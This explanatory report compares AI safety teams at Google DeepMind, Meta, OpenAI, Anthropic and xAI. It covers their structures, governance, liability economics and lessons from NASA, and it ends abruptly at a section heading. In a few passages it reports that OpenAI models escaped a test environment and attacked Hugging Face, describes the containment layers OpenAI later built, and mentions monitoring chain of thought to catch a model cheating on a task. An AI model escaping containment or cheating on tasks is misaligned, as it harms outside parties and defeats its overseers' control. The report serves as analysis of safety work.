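# AI safety teams inside large technology companies and at stand-alone AI developers

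## The five companies and their safety teams

An AI safety team is a group at an AI company whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the harm that the company's models could cause. Some of these teams work inside a conglomerate, which here means a large company whose AI lab is one of several businesses. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, and Meta builds AI models alongside Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Other teams work at a stand-alone developer, which has no parent company and mainly builds and sells its own models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are stand-alone developers. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, was roughly one too until the rocket company SpaceX bought it in February 2026.

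Whether the difference matters bears on several practical decisions. A safety researcher with two job offers has to guess which employer will still pay for her work in three years, and which will listen when her results are unwelcome. A foundation that funds safety research has to decide how much of the work it can leave to the companies. A regulator has to decide whether the same duties suit a firm with a handful of AI products and a firm that adds AI to dozens of existing products. A rich parent company could plausibly help or hurt safety work. It can fund a safety team through a bad year, but it can also press the lab to release a model because the rest of the company needs it.

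### What safety teams do

The term covers five rather different kinds of work, and no two companies divide them among their staff in the same way.

Alignment research is work on making a model reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. At Google DeepMind, the AGI Safety and Alignment Team does this work (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work). *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes the team as the lab's main group working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. Its methods include amplified oversight, in which AI systems help people judge answers that are too long or too technical to check unaided, and interpretability, which looks for the causes of a model's behaviour in its internal computations. Researchers also study how well an observer can catch a model misbehaving.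 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that cheats on a task. A monitor can catch the model far more easily if it states its intention in its chain of thought, the text it produces before it answers.

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could give serious help with, for example, biological weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI created its Preparedness team for this work in 2023. According to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026), the team assessed cyber threats, biological threats and the possibility that models would act with more autonomy. These evaluations can delay a product. In September 2026 OpenAI rated its model Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first model to receive that rating. By OpenAI's account, Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems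 and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company said it delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections.

Responsibility and policy work deals with how models affect the people who use them and with what a company should allow. Google's responsibility team does this and also tests new models for risks, including cybersecurity threats. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) puts the team at roughly 90 people. OpenAI's nearest equivalent looks much smaller, partly because other staff check its new models for cybersecurity threats. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*, relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that the company's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, was its only dedicated ethicist when she left in 2026.

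Trust and safety staff write and enforce the rules for using a company's products. They decide which requests a chatbot should refuse and which accounts the company should close. Shallow Review's *Google Deepmind*, an undated catalogue entry on the lab's safety work, lists a "Mitigations" group whose tasks include banning accounts, training models to refuse, and making them resist jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals). This work is much older than chatbots at Google and Meta, which have policed users' posts and videos for well over a decade.

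Security at AI companies now also includes containing their own models, in addition to protecting models and computers from thieves. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI says it has since rebuilt its research systems in layers. Sandboxes limit what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to get out.

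Two kinds of document link this work to decisions. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic the Responsible Scaling Policy. The "Critical" level that Astra reached comes from OpenAI's framework. A system card, or model card, is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks, usually published on the day of release. In outline, evaluators test the model, compare the results with the framework's thresholds, and tell the company which safeguards the model needs. A review body or an executive then decides whether to go ahead. OpenAI requires a safety review before its own employees can use a model outside research, and another before the model goes to customers. An internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review those decisions, and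 a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, but the wording doesn't specify how often either body does so.

Companies also have to choose whether safety staff work among the people who build the models or apart from them. According to Tom's Guide, a team that arrives at the end of development finds problems after the company has made the important choices, but a team inside the research division may lose the standing to object to a release. OpenAI moved its safety teams closer to the builders in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company put them under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Conglomerates face the same choice, so a safety team's place in the organisation is a separate question from who owns the company.

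### The five companies in December 2026

| Company | Owner | Listed or private | Who runs it | Safety units | Published team size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Alphabet is listed | Koray Kavukcuoglu, under Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai; Demis Hassabis is chairman | AGI Safety and Alignment Team (in DeepMind); responsibility team (in Google's global affairs department) | Responsibility: about 90 (August 2026). AGI Safety and Alignment: 30 to 50 (2024) |
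| Meta | Public shareholders | Listed | Mark Zuckerberg | Safety and alignment staff within Meta Superintelligence Labs | No known figure |
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and outside investors | Private | Sam Altman | Safety Systems; Preparedness (its status is in dispute) | No known figure |
| Anthropic | Public shareholders, including its founders | Listed since 19 November 2026 | Dario Amodei | Alignment Science, Interpretability, Frontier Red Team, Safeguards | No known figure |
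| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | SpaceX | SpaceX has been listed since June 2026 | Elon Musk | No unit known by name | No known figure |

The teams are less clearly defined than the table suggests. Google DeepMind gives the most detail. The 2025 recruitment post *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring* describes two branches, one for AGI alignment and one for frontier safety, which develops and applies the Frontier Safety Framework. Four people led the team then, but *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) names only Rohin Shah as its leader. The estimate of 30 to 50 people is two years old, depends on who is counted as part of the team, and excludes staff who work on the safety of current products. The lab's leadership also changed in 2026, when Hassabis gave up day-to-day control and Kavukcuoglu, previously the lab's chief technology officer, took over under Pichai, according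 to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*.

The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*, a spokesperson denied this and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Both sides agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for the separate subjects, but they dispute whether people spread out in this way still make up a team. This matters for any count of safety staff, because a company can change the number by reorganizing, without anyone gaining or losing a job. Madry, who led Preparedness until mid-2024 and left OpenAI in May 2026, agreed in October to return, though to work with the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on the safety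 problems of more capable AI.

Anthropic has used the same unit names for some years and may have regrouped the people behind them. Little is public about how Meta arranges its safety staff inside the labs. The most recent person named as leading safety at xAI is co-founder Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety until he left in February 2026, according to *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026). When a company names no safety unit, outsiders cannot tell whether nobody does the work or the company does not talk about it.

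### How the division has shifted

A few years ago, Alphabet and Meta were old, listed and rich, while the companies that did little but build AI were young, private and dependent on investors. Three events in 2026 complicated this contrast.

On 2 February 2026 Musk announced that SpaceX was buying xAI (Tamsut 2026, *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*). He was already chief executive of both companies (Gerut 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). xAI had not been purely an AI company since March 2025, when it merged with the social network X. In June SpaceX raised $75 billion by selling shares to the public, which made xAI a division of a listed conglomerate about four months after the sale was announced.

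Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the proceeds at $81.3 billion, breaking SpaceX's record. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls it the first publicly traded frontier AI company, which is true only if one excludes companies such as Alphabet, for which frontier AI is one part of the business. Anthropic still has no parent company, but it now has public shareholders, and Alphabet's Google was among the companies that bought a further $26 billion of its shares in a private placement.

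OpenAI is the only one of the five that remains private. Altman said in September that it would not list in 2026, and *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) quotes him as calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public", given everything happening with safety. *OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says* (UA.News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said on 4 November that the company would probably be ready in 2027. The planned listing may already be shaping the company, but the evidence for pressure from investors is weak. The original version of Constantin's article described the break-up of Preparedness as streamlining ahead of a share sale, and OpenAI disputes the article's account. Altman's explanation for the delay also deserves some caution, since he has the most reason to present it as a matter of principle.

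So a stand-alone lab is no longer necessarily private, and a comparison has to treat stand-alone status and private ownership separately. Four of the five labs now answer to public shareholders, directly or through a parent company.

### Where ownership could make a difference

In a conglomerate, commercial pressure on a safety team comes from executives who want the lab's models in the company's other products, while in a stand-alone company it comes from investors and the need for income. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports from Anthropic's prospectus that its models are its main source of revenue, so a safety team that delays a Claude model delays a good part of the business. Alphabet could lose a quarter of model sales with little effect, though it might suffer if its search engine fell behind a rival's. Some people inside Google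 have felt pressure from its shareholders. Jeff Dean, its long-serving chief scientist, left in 2026 to start a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. He told *The New York Times*, according to Axios, that the new company might make decisions against its own financial interest. He was talking about scientific research, but the same reasoning could apply to safety.

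Legal and compliance layers are the lawyers, privacy reviewers and auditors whose approval a product or publication needs. Large, old companies have more of them, often because a regulator forced the company to hire them. They can stop a harmful release or keep a safety researcher from publishing an embarrassing finding, and it is not clear in advance which effect is larger.

A safety team depends on its company's financial stability to keep its staff and its compute, the computing capacity it needs to test models and run experiments. Safety researchers compete for compute with colleagues who want it to train the next model. If money runs short, a safety team is easy to cut because its work brings in no revenue. A parent company with other income can ease a shortage if it chooses to.

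How widely a safety rule applies within a company depends on how many products the company has and who controls them. A rule at Anthropic has to cover a chatbot, a coding tool and the customers who build on its models. At Google the same rule might have to cover search, phones, email and video, each with its own managers, and a lab that writes a good policy may have no authority over the team that ships the feature. But a rule that does hold across Google would protect far more people.

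### The trouble with comparing five companies

It is hard to tell whether ownership affects a safety team's influence, mainly because there are so few companies to compare and they differ in much more than ownership. Anthropic is the clearest example. Its founders left OpenAI in 2021 because, according to WGCU, they were concerned that OpenAI was not on a path to develop AI safely. If Anthropic's safety team turns out to have more influence than Meta's, the reason could be that Anthropic has no parent company, or equally that founders who cared enough about safety to resign over it hired people like themselves. The founders also chose the company's structure, so their beliefs may explain both its ownership and its safety work.

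Differences in age and size also make it hard to isolate the effect of ownership. Google was founded in 1998, Meta in 2004, OpenAI in 2015, Anthropic in 2021 and xAI in 2023. Google and Meta are conglomerates that grew up before modern AI, and they have long litigation histories and tens of thousands of employees who don't work on AI. A slow legal review at Google may result from its being a conglomerate, or just from its size and age. OpenAI and Anthropic are both stand-alone companies but have very different histories with their safety staff, which suggests that ownership cannot be the whole explanation.

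With only five companies, split two against three by ownership, no ranking of their safety work could meet the usual statistical standard for showing that ownership matters. The ranking most favourable to stand-alone developers would put OpenAI and Anthropic in the top two places, above Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. But there are ten ways to choose two companies out of five, so those two would take the top places one time in ten by chance alone. Researchers commonly ask for odds of one in twenty or longer before they treat a pattern as more than luck.

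The five companies are linked through their founders, ownership and staff. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, Musk co-founded OpenAI before he started xAI, and Google owns part of Anthropic. Kyle Kosic, one of xAI's founders, left for OpenAI in 2024. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 set off a public argument about safety, had also worked at OpenAI. People who move presumably take ideas about how to run a safety team with them, which would make the companies more alike than their ownership alone would suggest.

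Following a single company through a change of owner avoids part of the problem, because its founders and most of its history stay the same. xAI's sale to SpaceX looks like such a case, but Musk controlled xAI both before and after the sale. Ba left about a week after the announcement, in a wave of departures whose reasons Nolan found unclear. Anthropic's listing is only weeks old. The Hugging Face attack could also explain any change at these companies since July 2026, because it gave every developer a reason to rethink its safety work.

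## What economic and organisational theory predicts

Comparing five companies can't show whether ownership matters, but economists and accident investigators have studied similar problems in other industries, and their work suggests what to look for. Most of this work is not about AI, so applying it to AI labs requires extra assumptions. Depending on the conditions, each idea can favour large technology companies, stand-alone developers, or neither.

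### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Lawyers call a person or company "judgment proof" if it cannot pay everything a court orders it to pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this weakens the incentive to prevent accidents. A company can't lose more than it has, so it treats a liability larger than its assets as if it equalled those assets. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one.

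Let x be the cost of a company's precautions, p(x) the probability of an accident with those precautions, L the harm from an accident and y the company's assets. The best level of care for society minimises x + p(x) × L. If the law makes the company pay for every accident it causes (strict liability) and the company is indifferent to risk, it will minimise x + p(x) × min(L, y). When y is less than L, the company takes too little care, and if y is small enough it takes none.

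Suppose an AI developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 billion of harm, and a precaution that costs $1 billion a year would cut that chance to 0.5%. To the developer, the precaution is worth 0.005 times the harm or its own assets, whichever is smaller, because it can't lose more than it has. A company with $3 trillion could pay for the whole harm, so it values the precaution at $2.5 billion a year and buys it. A company with $100 billion values it at only $0.5 billion and doesn't. The precaution is worth its price only to companies with more than $200 billion in assets.

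The table repeats the calculation for a company with $1.5 trillion and for a harm of $5 trillion.

| Who bears the loss | Value of the precaution if the harm is $500bn | Value of the precaution if the harm is $5tn |
|---|---|---|
| Company with $100bn | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
| Company with $1.5tn | $2.5bn | $7.5bn |
| Company with $3tn | $2.5bn | $15bn |
| Society as a whole | $2.5bn | $25bn |

With the smaller harm, the company with $1.5 trillion has as much reason to be careful as the one with $3 trillion, because both could pay in full. None of the companies could pay in full for the larger harm. The two big companies would still buy the $1 billion precaution, but only the biggest would spend $10 billion on one, and none would spend $20 billion, although society would gain if one did.

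Conglomerates may have kept more of their advantage over stand-alone developers than these figures suggest, because market value overstates what a court could collect. Investors valued Anthropic at over $2 trillion when it listed, but market value reflects the profits that investors expect in future, and the accident behind the lawsuit would destroy some of those profits as customers left and regulators stepped in. Victims could take over a bankrupt company, but they would get the damaged business, and only after lenders with collateral had taken their share. If a court could collect only a tenth of market value (an invented figure), the company worth $1.5 trillion would have $150 billion at stake. The precaution would be worth $0.75 billion to it, so it would refuse to pay $1 billion, while the company worth $3 trillion would still buy the precaution.

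A stand-alone developer would probably lose a larger share of its value after an accident with one of its models than a conglomerate would. People would presumably keep using Google's search engine and email, whereas nearly all of Anthropic's value rests on its models. So the theory still favours conglomerates, at least for harms in the hundreds of billions.

Shavell also showed that companies with too few assets take on too many risky activities. In the example, the company with $100 billion skips the precaution and expects to pay 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion a year. It would therefore gain from releasing a model that earns $2 billion a year, even though the expected harm is $5 billion a year. A company that could pay in full would face a yearly cost of $3.5 billion even with the precaution, so it would not release the model.

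The advantage of a rich parent company disappears if courts can't reach the parent's money. A lab in a separate subsidiary may be as judgment proof as a start-up, unless a court holds the parent liable or the law bases fines on the whole group's turnover. Shavell lists parent liability as one remedy, but notes that it reduces risk only to the extent that the parent has assets at stake and can control what the subsidiary does.

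The gap between rich and poor companies also narrows under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law required the precaution in the example, a company that bought it would owe nothing after an accident. A company with $100 billion would break even, because buying would save its whole expected payment of $1 billion. Any richer company would buy, so the dividing line falls from $200 billion to $100 billion. This works only if judges can define proper care, which is difficult for a technology that changes every few months. Shavell assumed that care takes effort but no money, and MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, found that the ranking of the two rules can change when precautions cost money. The correction is tiny in this example because it applies only in the rare year when the company goes bankrupt.

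Compulsory insurance could make a small company pay, through its premiums, for all the harm it can be expected to cause. It would then no longer take on activities that cost society more than they earn. In Shavell's model, a company that is indifferent to risk has no reason to buy full cover voluntarily, since part of the premium would pay for losses it would never have to bear. Whether an insured company would also take more care depends on what the insurer can observe. If the insurer can't observe precautions, a fully insured company has no reason to pay for them, and may be less careful than if its own assets were at risk. This is a real worry for AI, because an insurer would have trouble judging how well a company tests its models. A law could instead require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that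 this may keep some companies with low assets out altogether. In AI, such a law would favour conglomerates.

### Pay and the things nobody can measure

Liability matters to a company's owners, but the people who build and test models respond to their own pay and promotion. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied workers who divide their attention among several tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

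In the simplest version of the model, the worker finds all tasks equally tiring and cares only about total effort and pay. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, then draws all the worker's attention away from the unmeasured one. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay a fixed salary. This result depends on Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus.

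At an AI company, sales and user numbers are easy to count, but safety successes are hard to count because they are often accidents that didn't happen. Bonuses and share awards that depend on growth should therefore draw effort away from safety. This effect looks stronger at a stand-alone developer, whose share price depends mostly on selling models, than at Alphabet, where the value of an engineer's shares depends mostly on advertising. But Alphabet could easily create the same problem by paying a product manager according to how many people use its chatbot. In this theory, ownership matters only insofar as it changes how people are paid.

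The prediction reverses when the tasks help each other. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the best bonus for the measured task is proportional to B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂. B₁ and B₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task makes the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete, C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should shrink, possibly below zero. If doing one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should grow. Alignment research seems partly to help sales, because customers want a model that does what they ask. Dangerous-capability evaluations use up compute and time before a release, and few customers would notice if the company skipped them. Strong sales incentives might well increase one kind of safety work and reduce the other within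 the same company.

Companies could also try to measure safety and reward it, but staff might then try to raise the score instead of improving safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who gave her pupils answers to a state test in 1989 to improve her own performance rating. A team whose bonus depended on a published safety score would also be tempted to game it, though usually in subtler ways.

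"Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses" (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) favours splitting the work, so that one employee gets the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another gets the rest, with weak ones. This is an argument for a separate safety team on a steady salary, at either kind of company.

### Budgets set by headquarters

A separate team still needs a budget. Jeremy Stein's *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (1997) deals with companies that have several projects and too little money to fund them all. A bank can refuse to lend to a project, but a company's headquarters controls its projects and can move money from one to another. Stein calls this "winner-picking" and concludes that it can create value even if headquarters can't raise any extra money from outside.

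Belonging to a conglomerate both protects and threatens an AI lab. Headquarters can fund the lab through a year when investors lose interest in AI, but it can also move the lab's budget to a more promising business. Even if the lab is protected, its safety team may not be, because an executive who favours the most promising units has little reason to choose one that earns nothing. Stand-alone developers have such executives too.

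*Internal versus External Capital Markets* (Gertner, Scharfstein and Stein, 1994) compared funding from a parent company with a bank loan. It argued that a parent monitors its units more closely and can more easily put a failing unit's assets to other uses, but that the unit's managers have weaker incentives to be enterprising. A safety team in a parent-funded unit might benefit if managers are less eager to launch products, but the parent could also reassign the team's staff and computers within weeks.

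Stein's later model with David Scharfstein, in *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (2000), predicts nearly the opposite of winner-picking. In the model, division managers lobby the chief executive, who answers to outside investors and may find it easier to reward managers with larger budgets than with cash. Strong divisions end up subsidising weak ones, in a kind of "socialism". A safety team could benefit if its leader had enough bargaining power, for example because rival labs wanted to hire her, but a struggling product could just as easily absorb money that the lab needed.

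Which model fits better may depend on the company. Stein expects headquarters to choose well among a small, focused set of projects, which describes Meta better than Alphabet. The state of the capital markets matters more. A parent company's protection is valuable when outside money is scarce, but in a year of record share sales like 2026 it was worth little, and headquarters could still take the money away.

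### Independence and access

Who pays for safety work was also a central problem in the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. A piece of foam that struck its left wing during launch caused the shuttle to break up as it returned to Earth in February 2003, killing all seven people on board. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's culture and organisation had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

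NASA had plenty of safety rules and staff to apply them. But the shuttle programme "bought" safety services from the safety offices of NASA's space centres, so the experts' jobs depended on the managers they were supposed to check. One official at the Johnson Space Center held four roles across the centre, the programme and headquarters, and was in effect reviewing his own work before a launch. The safety offices couldn't do detailed analyses themselves, so at meetings they could only approve the programme's engineering or argue with people who almost always had more information.

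NASA received warnings for decades that its safety offices lacked independence. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress required separate safety offices, but their funding stayed tied to the programmes they oversaw. After the Challenger accident in 1986, a commission recommended an independent office with direct authority over safety. NASA set up the office without giving it that authority, and the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the funding again in 1990. The new office changed little, and the same could easily happen at an AI company that creates a safety team without independent funding or authority.

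The Columbia Accident Investigation Board admired the Navy's nuclear reactor programme, which had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The programme's engineers set the technical requirements and control any exceptions to them, and managers responsible for cost and schedule can't overrule them. The board also praised the Aerospace Corporation, which checks Air Force rockets before launch and has 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories. Air Force launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. That comparison is suggestive at best, since the rockets and budgets presumably differed too, and the board chose its examples because they had good records. The board recommended an independent engineering authority responsible for technical requirements and all exceptions to them, according to the text reproduced by Spaceflight Now.

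*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies a common risk management model to AI companies. The first line is the researchers and product managers, who are responsible for the risks they create. The second is the risk, legal and compliance staff who advise and challenge them. The third is internal audit, which examines the work of the first two lines and reports to the board, so that directors don't have to rely on what executives tell them.

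Schuett acknowledges weaknesses in the model. Second-line staff may sit too close to people whose job is to make money, and may not realise that they see only what the first line shows them. With several groups in charge, each may leave a problem to the others. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines reduce harm. The evidence on internal audit alone is a little better. One survey asked 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany about audited and unaudited units, and managers of the audited units perceived a greater fall in risk. The survey measured opinion, however, and managers may simply feel safer after an audit.

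A company that sets up a safety team faces a trade-off between access and independence. Evaluators who work beside the builders can read the code, run the unfinished model and hear about problems while they are still easy to fix. But they share a boss and a launch date with the people they assess, and may come to share their optimism. Evaluators in a separate department can object with less fear for their careers, but they learn about problems late and depend on others for information. When Google moved its responsibility team into global affairs, for instance, the team was further from the researchers but still under Google's executives.

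The Aerospace Corporation largely avoided the trade-off between independence and access because it had the funding for both. Its staff follow a rocket from design until after launch and do their own analysis. The equivalent at an AI company would be a safety team with a protected budget, its own compute, full access to models during training, and the power to stop a release. Either kind of company could set this up. A conglomerate could find the money more easily, and a stand-alone developer would have fewer layers of management between the evaluators and the chief executive.

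Conglomerates have a modest lead in existing risk-management structures. Schuett found that big technology companies had internal audit teams and that smaller labs usually did not. He counted DeepMind among the smaller labs, despite its owner. But the audit and risk teams at the big companies mostly neglected harm to society, and the risk teams focused mainly on lawsuits and reputation. Schuett also notes that most listed companies use the three lines model, so Anthropic's move to the stock market could affect its risk management more than its lack of a parent company does. NASA's safety staff lacked independence even though the agency had neither shareholders nor a parent company, which is a reason not to expect ownership to make much difference.

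### Whether a valuable brand helps or hurts

A company with a valuable brand has more to lose from a scandal, and it can lose customers without any court order, which partly makes up for the limits of liability. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model offers some support for this view. It treats customers' goodwill as an asset that is very hard to measure. A person who owns such an asset has a reason to look after it, while an employee on commission neglects it. A founder with a large stake in the company should therefore protect its name more carefully than a manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's users. But a brand mostly gives a company reason to prevent embarrassing failures that the public can see, and less reason to guard against a catastrophe that has never happened.

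The opposite prediction is that a company with a valuable brand has more reason to release products quickly, because it has an existing business to defend. If chatbots replace search engines, Alphabet would lose far more by being late than a start-up would, so another month of testing requested by its safety team would be very expensive.

The two predictions differ most clearly for products that carry a company's main brand and also face a new rival. If fear of scandal dominates, Google should wait longest before adding a flawed AI feature to search, where a mistake would damage its name most. If fear of falling behind dominates, it should release the feature fastest there and take more time over minor products. The test would compare releases within one company, to keep founders and history the same, after evaluators had found similarly serious problems. It would need the dates when evaluators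 reported each problem and when the company released each product. Companies publish release dates but seldom the dates of internal warnings, so the best evidence would probably come from court records or former employees.

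## Charters and accounts: who controls the companies and who pays

Companies seldom publish their internal safety warnings, but listed companies must disclose who controls their votes and how much money they have. Although OpenAI is still private, its agreement with California's attorney general about its structure is public. Outsiders can use documents like these to work out who has the legal power to overrule a safety decision and roughly how long a company could keep paying its safety staff if sales fell.

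Someone above a chief executive might stop him from releasing a model that his evaluators wanted to hold back, and investors might try to make him release one that he held back at the evaluators' request. A company's charter can make one of these interventions easy and the other almost impossible.

### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic has the most complicated arrangement of the five companies. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US financial regulator before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of share. Three of them exist only to allocate control of the company.

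The public can buy Anthropic's Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Its Class N shares give the same claim on profits but no vote, except where the law requires one. Business partners, including Google and Amazon, hold most of the Class N shares.

Anthropic's only Class T share belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The share lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board, which is four of seven directors according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). At first they could elect only one of five directors, and that number was to rise to three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023).

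*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees in office in October, when one seat was empty: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. None of them made a career in AI safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely for his newsletter thezvi, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

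There is also only one Class F share, owned by Founder LLC, a company whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders. On ordinary shareholder matters, this share always carries 50.1% of the votes, however many other shares exist. If Class A shareholders have 10 billion votes, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion, and its votes increase in proportion if Anthropic issues more Class A shares. Anthropic wrote in the filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

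Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so any four can normally decide how to use the share, and Dario Amodei can't decide alone. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes generally split the way the Class A votes did. The founders therefore choose the three directors that the trust doesn't, and outside shareholders normally choose none.

The founders' power starts to lapse if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. After a further 450 days, Anthropic takes the share back without paying for it, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a summary of the final prospectus. The trust keeps its right to pick directors after that, and Class A shareholders decide the rest.

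Class E shares go to employees other than the founders. They carry no claim on profits and give holders a vote on only a few matters. Mowshowitz reports that an employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares the employee has pledged to charity, and that the class expires when the founders' share does.

The founders can't remove the trust's power with their 50.1% of the vote, which applies only to ordinary matters. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Class E votes cover what *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) calls "specified protections". Before the filing, *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026) described the employees' role as breaking ties on some corporate issues.

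How well this protects the trust depends on how large a majority the founders would need among the staff and on which staff have the most votes. People who have pledged a lot of shares to charity probably joined early and care about the company's mission. They might defend the four outside trustees, but they might equally side with founders they have known for years. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concluded that under the older charter the company couldn't disempower the trust without the trust's consent. If that reading was correct, the new structure made the trust easier to overrule.

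If Amodei decided to release a model against his evaluators' advice, the trustees couldn't order him to stop, because the S-1 denies them authority over daily management or strategy. They couldn't dismiss him either, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. The trustees elect four directors, and they would have to persuade those directors to act or replace them with others who would. That could take weeks, while a company can release a model in an afternoon. Kevin Frazier, a law specialist at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement for executives to leave such a decision to the board.

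Anthropic wrote in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it expected the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and long-range questions. They might, for example, make sure that the company's leaders have reasons to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks.

If Amodei instead held a model back, angry investors could sell their shares but could not outvote the founders. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, which gives its directors a legal reason to accept lower profits. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the company warned investors in the filing that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests. The charter therefore protects a cautious chief executive from investors, but it gives the public much less protection from an incautious one.

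The founders, unlike the trustees, also have a great deal of money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each founder. At the $70 to $78 a share that Anthropic proposed on 10 November, each holding was worth $17 billion to $19 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but at those prices each would still keep more than $3 billion.

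### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it, but can appoint and remove every director under a memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general. Anthropic's trustees choose only four of its seven directors. But the trustees gain nothing when Anthropic's shares rise, while the Foundation grows much richer if OpenAI does well.

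Both companies' boards can in principle stop a release, but OpenAI also gives that power explicitly to a committee. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release, even if the model meets all of OpenAI's own thresholds. Sam Altman, or someone he designates, makes the first decision after the Safety Advisory Group gives its advice. To overrule that decision, the committee would have to hear about the problem in time and be willing to act.

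The committee has some independence from the company's commercial board. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends commercial board meetings without a vote. But many of the Foundation's other directors sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for such directors "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

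### Founders' votes at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

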